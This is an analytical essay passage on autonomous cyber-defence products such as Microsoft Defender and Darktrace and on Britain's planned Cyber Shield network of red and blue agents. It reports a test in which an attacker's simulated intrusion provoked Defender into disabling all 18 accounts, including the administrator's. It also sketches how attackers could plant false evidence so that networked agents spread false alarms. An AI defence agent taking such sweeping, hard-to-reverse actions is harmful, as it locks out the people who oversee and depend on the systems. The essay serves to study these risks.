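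A defensive product can do great harm even when it only applies fixed rules. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a routine update to its signatures, the patterns its software used to recognise known malware. One signature wrongly matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run many basic services. On computers with a common version of Windows XP, the software quarantined the file, and affected machines lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly.

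McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a connection could not download the fix, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Some hospitals in Rhode Island reportedly postponed elective surgery and limited their emergency rooms to trauma patients.

This was the simplest form of automation. The harm was large because every affected machine had the same file and received the same mistake on the same day. Removing autonomy from a product would therefore not eliminate side effects, because simple automation can also cause them.

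Fixed rules still misfire on the same file, svchost.exe, though with milder results. In tests by Prinos and Brush, a Defender rule against password theft fired 55 times, and svchost.exe triggered 38 of those events. The rule blocked a particular operation and left the file in place. Quarantining the file would have repeated the 2010 incident on a small scale in the laboratory.

An autonomous product that weighs the whole situation can avoid disabling a machine that a signature would have wrongly disabled, and its errors are more likely to differ between organisations. But an engineer can read a faulty signature, reproduce the fault and delete the signature, whereas Prinos and Brush could see which account Defender had contained but not why. Defender's behaviour also changed during the nine days of their study, so a customer learns less about future behaviour from testing such a product than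 from testing a signature.

Microsoft trains its detectors centrally and distributes them to all its customers, so a bad detector could still cause the same error in many places. Releasing updates gradually is a sensible protection against this, and it would probably have limited the damage in 2010.

### Attackers who provoke the defender

An attacker may be able to disrupt an organisation by triggering its own defences. This is possible even when the defences are not autonomous. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows an employee's username can lock that employee out by repeatedly entering wrong ones. With an autonomous system, the responses an attacker could trigger are more powerful.

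Enriquez (2026) tested Defender's automatic containment in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), he built a test organisation with 18 user accounts and simulated an intruder's activity across several of them. Once Defender detected an attack with high confidence, it disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep the feature on and exempt particular users or devices where their operations require it.

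A higher confidence threshold would not reliably prevent this. The activity imitated a real intrusion, so Defender was right to flag it, and its detections would presumably count as successes in a measure of precision. The response was correct by Defender's own standard but had the effect of a denial-of-service attack.

The result has limits, because an organisation with thousands of accounts might not lose them all, and an intruder who can act through several accounts could do a lot of damage anyway. Provocation would still be useful to that intruder. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Institute, the training organisation that published the paper, told CSO Online that attackers could disable administrators' accounts to delay the response.

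*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists the defence's need for reliability among nine asymmetries that favour attackers. Attackers can exploit that need through provocation. They can try many times and lose little when an attempt fails, but fooling a defender with authority over every account just once may be enough to cause an outage.

Organisations may give a product this authority for reasons that have little to do with its reliability. Ullrich considers automatic containment most important where security teams lack resources. QNET has a small team and relies on Defender for the first five minutes of a serious incident, and Darktrace advertises that one municipality saved $196,000 a year in staffing. These reasons are understandable, and a mediocre product may well be better than no protection at night. But the organisations with the strongest reasons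 to delegate also have the fewest people to notice and reverse a wrong containment.

### Four conditions for acting unasked

Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion article, proposes that autonomous defence needs context, constraint, reversibility and transparency. Context means knowing what a machine does, what depends on it and how much harm its loss would cause. Defender had reasonable context at QNET, where one workstation was at stake. In Enriquez's test, it apparently assessed each account on the evidence against it and gave too little weight to the effect of losing them all.

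That failure also concerns constraint, which the article describes as keeping actions tightly scoped and expanding them as confidence in the product grows. Microsoft's limits mostly apply to one machine or account at a time. A limit on the total would have helped more, such as a rule that Defender may disable no more than three accounts in an hour without approval. TOLERANCE, the self-repairing service, has a similar rule for servers that are being rebuilt. An attacker could use up the allowance by getting unimportant accounts disabled and then act through others, so the limit would reduce the harm from provocation but weaken protection somewhat. Enriquez recommends system-level constraints and safeguards that take an account's privileges into consideration.

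Microsoft rightly emphasises reversibility, since an analyst can release a laptop in moments. But the analyst needs a working account to do so. If Defender has disabled the administrators' accounts, the analyst will need a separate emergency account that was kept outside Defender's control. Prinos and Brush also found that staff could release contained users only by hand in the portal, which would be slow after a mass containment. According to Microsoft's documentation, cited in the blog post on automatic isolation, a laptop that sends all its traffic through a company's private network may be unable to reach the Defender service once isolated. A remote release might therefore never arrive. McAfee's customers had the same difficulty in 2010, because quarantining the file had also cut off the route for repairing it.

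Of the conditions, transparency has had the most direct test in a real incident. In spring 2025, CSO Online reports, an employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The security analysts, unaware that Defender had done this, mistook the restrictions for signs that the attack was spreading and called in senior staff for an emergency. Defender adds a label and a yellow banner to incidents in which it intervenes, but these help only people looking at the right screen. Prinos and Brush found that even a clear record of what the product did may not explain why.

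The four conditions are useful for finding weaknesses, but the article doesn't specify how fully a product must meet each one. A product could meet three of them well and still be unsuitable for a machine where the fourth matters most.

### Harm that outlasts the rollback

Releasing a machine from containment reconnects it but does not make up for the work it missed. If a hospital's laboratory equipment stops halfway through an analysis, the sample may be spoiled, and the patient's condition may have changed before another can be taken. If a chemical plant's control computer loses contact with its sensors while a reactor is heating, reconnecting it an hour later will not recover the batch, and the heat may already have injured someone. Rhode Island's hospitals could reschedule the operations they postponed in 2010, but patients who need emergency treatment cannot always wait.

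Waiting can also do permanent harm. Nobody can retrieve records once an intruder has copied them, and an attacker who reaches the reactor's controls may be more dangerous than a lost connection. Allowing only reversible actions would therefore protect the process from harmful defensive measures but leave it open to attack, as would exempting the machine from Defender.

Automatic release limits how long an interruption lasts, which is enough for an office laptop but not for a process that fails within minutes. Both products can instead block only the attack's traffic, which is better if they identify that traffic correctly. The owner can do more by changing the equipment. Isolation is far less harmful, whether or not it was justified, if a pump can finish its dose without a network or a reactor has independent controls that cool it safely when the connection drops.

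## Britain's plan for a national network of defensive agents

Cyber Shield, a British government programme, would link defensive agents across many organisations, whereas Microsoft's and Darktrace's products defend one customer at a time. An attack on a water company could then change what a hospital's agent does. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, set out the plan on 7 July 2026. With so many organisations linked, they may want different things from their agents, and one mistake could affect many of them at once.

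### What is planned and what exists

According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the plan pairs "red" agents, which would probe systems for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which would defend those systems in real time, under the control of the organisations that own them. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* adds that owners, government bodies or regulators would set the agents' limits, and that the agents would not necessarily need a person to intervene.

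The NCSC lists six functions the system will need. The last column of this table is an inference from those descriptions, not the NCSC's own assessment.

| Function | What the agents would do | Likely effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Make significant changes to working systems, in ways users can understand and trust | Depends on the change |
| Federation | Work for one organisation or join national operations, and communicate securely | A forged message misleads many agents |
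| Discovery and mitigation | Find and deal with weaknesses faster than people can | A bad repair stops a service |
| Shared insight | Use one organisation's experience to detect and contain threats in another | A false warning leads agents to isolate healthy machines |
| National scanning | Check important British internet addresses for exposed weaknesses | Somebody investigates a problem that isn't there |
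| National mitigation | Block domains known to be malicious, across the country | Many organisations lose the same service |

The Record reports that scanning already exists in some form but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC acknowledges that some functions need significant research progress. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes a plan to identify weaknesses first and progress towards automated repair later. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a related pilot, Project DROMOS, used advanced AI models to search government code and found hundreds of potential issues. Someone still has to confirm and fix each issue.

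In May, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, described a capability that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. The July plan gave no timetable, but by November the NCSC was calling Cyber Shield a five-year programme. The October Budget provided £60 million for what Professional Security's *Budget comments* calls the programme's first phase, including a £25 million fund for British companies. The government will also scope a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing agentic security tools. But the Treasury did not say when the tools would be deployed or how far they would act without human oversight, as Stan (2026) notes in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*.

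The division of labour became clearer in November. According to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, by the technology trade body techUK, the NCSC will supply the platform and the intelligence, while security companies and open-source developers build and run the agents. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport will help design the protocols and standards. techUK was still asking how its members could take part. Late that month, Galbraith (2026), in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, argued that success depends on execution as well as technology. Cyber Shield had money, partners and some working scanners, but none of these accounts describes a blue agent defending a live network.

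### The argument from speed

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* quotes the NCSC's argument that activities which once took attackers weeks can now take minutes. The agency also expects that attackers will soon run entire intrusions without human help. If an attack can finish before an analyst has read the first alert, a defence that waits for the analyst will fail, however skilled the analyst is. Hiring more analysts would not help much, because each still needs time to read the alerts.

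The number of flaws makes the problem worse. In October, Britain's AI minister said that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector, Stan reports. A team testing and installing ten patches a week would need almost a year to fix them all, and attackers can run similar tools. That same month, flaws known as PHP2Shell forced government websites across Europe offline.

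There is also good evidence that agents can break into real networks. The July intrusion at Hugging Face was one of several. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes rapid progress by agents on realistic attack scenarios. Neither account gives timings, so they are stronger evidence that agents can carry out attacks than that agents do so in minutes.

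Criminals have also started to use such tools, quickly adopting ARTEX and similar frameworks that began as legitimate software for testing a network's defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a security firm that tracked 8,105 machines running these frameworks, though some of the machines may belong to legitimate testers. *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) reports that in July the NCSC had not yet detected attacks by fully autonomous AI systems, so the threat appears to have grown within months.

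So far, though, the damage has been less than the warnings suggested. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but Martin reported in September that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC's annual review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* lists these as flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and weaknesses in remote services. Even the ARTEX-like tools mostly look for leaked or default passwords and careless configurations, which an organisation can fix without an agent.

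MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) objects that fast attacks are nothing new. WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware worm, spread between networks without human help and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand of them because somebody activated its kill switch. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI created the problem, but WannaCry is also one of the better arguments for automatic containment, since no team of analysts could have approved isolating each machine in its path.

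Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how fast attackers work before they enter a system with how fast they move afterwards. The NCSC's claim about weeks and minutes concerns reconnaissance and the discovery of flaws, which happen before entry. Faster discovery is a reason to find and patch flaws sooner, and engineers can usually test a patch before installing it. Only speed after entry justifies letting an agent disconnect working machines without human approval. The evidence for such speed comes largely from self-spreading malware, which simple automation may be enough to handle.

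### Why attack is easier to automate

In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why defenders cannot simply copy attackers' use of AI. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones.

Chismon uses "political" to mean that an organisation has to agree on something. Heaton (2026) lists Chismon's examples in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*: getting a budget to replace an old server, finding a time when staff can patch a system, and winning approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. An agent that writes a perfect firewall rule in a second still has to wait for the organisation to approve it.

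According to Martin, Chismon also argues that attackers can easily tell whether an action worked, because the exploit runs or the malware contacts its owner, while defenders often have no such signal. If a company blocks an address and nothing bad happens, it may have stopped an attack or only blocked a customer. Designers of reward functions face this difficulty, which suggests that attackers' agents will also be easier to train.

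The other step concerns the consequences of failure. An attacker usually loses little when an attack fails, but a defender acts on the systems it is trying to protect, so a bad patch can take down the connection staff use to work from home. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence.

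He thinks defenders should still use agents, starting with the least risky actions. He judges risk by reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The illustrative ratings below show how these factors might apply to three actions.

| Factor | Summarise threat reports for an analyst | Isolate an office laptop | Block a domain nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One reader | One machine | Every connected organisation |
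| Impact if wrong | A misleading summary | One person stops work | Unknown in advance |
| Criticality | Low | Usually low | Could include hospitals |
| Predictability | Fairly high | High | Low |
| Reversibility | Easy | Easy | Easy to unblock, but missed work remains |

The third action fails on nearly every factor except the ease of unblocking, although it is close to the NCSC's own example of national mitigation. The NCSC limits that example to domains already known to be malicious, which should reduce the risk. The remaining danger is that a harmless domain has been wrongly identified as malicious.

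Chismon's proposed research would turn some of the political problems into technical ones. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that he wants ways to prove conclusively that a supposedly low-risk action is low risk. For instance, AI might analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route its users connect through, or take a program apart to find every network call it could make.

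The two methods would suit different gaps in knowledge. Suppose a hospital wants to close a network port because a month of logs shows no traffic on it. The logs would miss a program that uses the port once a quarter to send records to a regulator, but an analysis of the program could reveal the call. That proof would leave the manager approving the change with much less to fear. It would not settle a dispute over money or over whether the regulator's records matter more than the security risk.

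Chismon also promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence. In October, the NCSC added an AI chapter to its research problem book, which appears to be that agenda. He says that until the research succeeds, organisations cannot wait for agents to protect them and should keep improving their security in the traditional way.

### Whether the plan conflicts with the NCSC's own advice

The NCSC also co-wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the 2026 guide led by the Australian Signals Directorate. The guide advises organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. In its summary, which New Business republished, the NCSC says organisations should begin with tightly bounded pilots and never give an agent unrestricted access to critical systems. They should not deploy an agent if they cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

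A national network of agents that change critical systems in real time appears to be the opposite of this. One risk of using agents listed in the summary is that they can act faster than people can meaningfully review their actions, yet Cyber Shield is meant to act at that speed.

For now, the two positions mostly apply to different stages. The guide advises organisations on the agents they can buy today, while Cyber Shield is a research and development programme whose first steps follow similar advice. The NCSC plans to "test, iterate, scale", starting with selected defenders in government and critical sectors. Cyber Shield still has to develop reliability and explainability, which the guide treats as conditions for deployment. The summary itself says that agents can be beneficial in cyber defence.

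The tension between Cyber Shield and Chismon's post is greater, because the blue agents can never work at the speed that justifies them if a person must weigh every action. His proposed research could resolve this. People could approve a class of actions once, after proof that it is safe, and let agents carry out individual cases. That would be consistent with the guide, which calls for meaningful human oversight but does not require approval of every step. It would also meet Kott's objection to people interrupting a fast defence, because people would make their decisions beforehand.

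The agents could still be due before the proofs are ready, because the programme has a five-year deadline and nobody can schedule a research breakthrough. The government would then have to delay deployment, confine the agents to advice, or relax the standard it recommends to everyone else. The published plans do not specify what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, and that gap is more serious than any difference in tone between the documents.

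### What faster agents would not fix

The practitioners Computer Weekly interviewed generally welcomed Cyber Shield but doubted that organisations could use it. They all work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have an interest in being involved, but their doubts are specific and fit the incident figures.

Michael Adjej of Illumio thinks that old equipment and slow patching will prevent defence from working at machine speed. An agent may have no patch to install on a vulnerable machine that runs only on an obsolete operating system. This problem is common in government, and techUK cites an official estimate that about 28% of government technology is "legacy". Adjej also warns that agents could amplify existing weaknesses unless the NCSC explains how it will manage identity, data quality, suppliers and governance.

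Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks what will happen to the findings of a national scanner. If the organisations that receive them lack the staff to act, better scanning will lengthen the list of known but unrepaired flaws, a problem that Project DROMOS may face first.

Michael Jepson of CybaVerse says that his company often finds weak passwords, poor monitoring and configuration errors, and that many compromises result from process failures that an agent would not flag. He may be underestimating agents, since they can easily scan for default passwords. But an agent that finds a shared password on a ward's computers cannot easily change how nurses log in during an emergency. Pete Luban of AttackIQ agrees that basic weaknesses matter but thinks defenders cannot wait for AI-driven attacks to mature. He expects the hardest task to be getting government and companies to share intelligence that others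 trust.

The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI, while those with old technology fall behind and attract more attacks. If cost means that the best-protected organisations run blue agents first, Cyber Shield could widen this gap before narrowing it.

### Whose goal the agents would follow

Computer Weekly lists owners, government bodies and regulators as groups that could set an agent's limits, but does not report whose limit applies when they disagree. Under the C/L rule for isolating a suspicious machine, they would disagree because both the cost of blocking and the loss it prevents differ between organisations.

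Suppose, with invented figures, that shared intelligence gives a 20% chance that an attacker controls a supplier's server. Ninety offices use the server for printer software. Blocking it would cost each office 1,000, and a compromise would cost each 50,000. Ten hospitals use the same server to order medicines. Blocking it would cost each hospital 100,000, and a compromise would cost each 200,000. The thresholds for blocking are therefore 2% for an office and 50% for a hospital.

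| Policy | Cost of blocking | Expected loss from attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody blocks | 0 | 1,300,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Everybody blocks | 1,090,000 | 0 | 1,090,000 |
| Each owner applies its own threshold | 90,000 | 400,000 | 490,000 |

If a national agent had to block the server everywhere or nowhere, it would block it everywhere, and the hospitals would bear most of the loss. Letting each owner decide reduces the total loss by more than half. The best argument for federated control is that organisations can share the probability while keeping their own goals.

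The argument weakens when an attack spreads. Suppose an intruder in one hospital would also do 400,000 of harm to other organisations. The total expected loss from leaving that hospital connected is then 20% of 600,000, or 120,000, which is more than the 100,000 cost of blocking. The hospital stays connected because it counts only its own expected loss of 40,000. A regulator would have a reason to overrule it, and perhaps a duty to help pay for the interruption.

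Many owners also lack the knowledge to set a threshold. A small organisation will probably accept its supplier's default. If thousands do so, the supplier will in effect have set much of the national goal, even though every owner formally controls its own agent.

### Who answers for an outage

In its summary of the joint guide, the NCSC insists that people remain accountable for deploying an agent, for its access and safeguards, and for the consequences. It tells organisations to decide in advance who owns the agent, who monitors it and who can stop it. This advice is sensible for a single company, but Cyber Shield divides the same responsibilities among several bodies.

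If the NCSC's platform wrongly listed a medical supplier's domain as malicious, a security company's agent could read the list and block the domain at a hospital, delaying patients' treatment. The agent would be acting within limits that the hospital had approved and using a protocol that a government department had helped to design. It would be reasonable for the hospital to blame the list, for the NCSC to say that the agent should have checked it, and for the company to reply that the hospital had allowed automatic blocking.

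techUK reports that the government plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, and the Law Commission is reviewing product liability. An outage caused by a defence is not obviously a breach, so the consultation might not cover it. The Budget also gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents". It is unclear whether an agent that followed its instructions and still closed a hospital's pharmacy would count as rogue.

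In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the plan but lists clear accountability for automated decisions among the conditions for its success. Without it, owners have a strong incentive to keep their agents in an advisory mode, because a manager who permits an action may be blamed for it. Advisory mode would be safer for the manager but would lose most of the speed the programme is meant to provide.

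### One mistake in many networks

Sharing warnings increases the benefit of a correct one, since a warning from one attacked organisation can protect the rest, but it also increases the harm of a wrong one. Suppose 200 hospitals each run an agent with a 1% chance of wrongly blocking something essential on a given day. If the errors are independent, two hospitals are affected on an average day, and the chance of ten or more being affected on the same day is about 1 in 25,000. If all the agents instead follow one shared verdict with the same error rate, the average is still two, but every hospital is affected at once on one day in a hundred.

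Other hospitals can take patients if two are in trouble, but not if all 200 are. An evaluation that reported only the average error rate would miss this difference. McAfee's 2010 update was a real case of a shared mistake, and its fixed rules at least could not pass new conclusions to one another.

If many companies built the agents, a fault in one product would not affect the others. But the NCSC would supply intelligence to all of them, so an error in that intelligence could still affect every product. Agents could reduce this risk by sharing evidence instead of commands and checking it against local records. A hospital's agent might then find that staff had safely used a supposedly malicious domain for years. But the same check would delay the right response if an attacker had taken over the domain that morning.

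A gradual release involves a similar compromise. If ten of 200 hospitals apply a block 15 minutes before the others, a mistake affects only those ten, provided somebody notices it in time. The other 190 remain exposed to the threat in the meantime. That delay is probably acceptable for a patch or a suspicious domain, but against a worm like WannaCry it could defeat the purpose of the network.

Attackers could also exploit the sharing of warnings. Enriquez imitated an intruder and provoked Defender into disabling every account in one test organisation. Against a national network, an attacker might plant convincing false evidence in one poorly defended organisation, whose agent would then warn the rest. The NCSC says it will need to secure the means by which agents cooperate. But encryption and signatures prove only who sent a warning, so an uncompromised agent that an attacker has misled would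 send a correctly signed false alarm.
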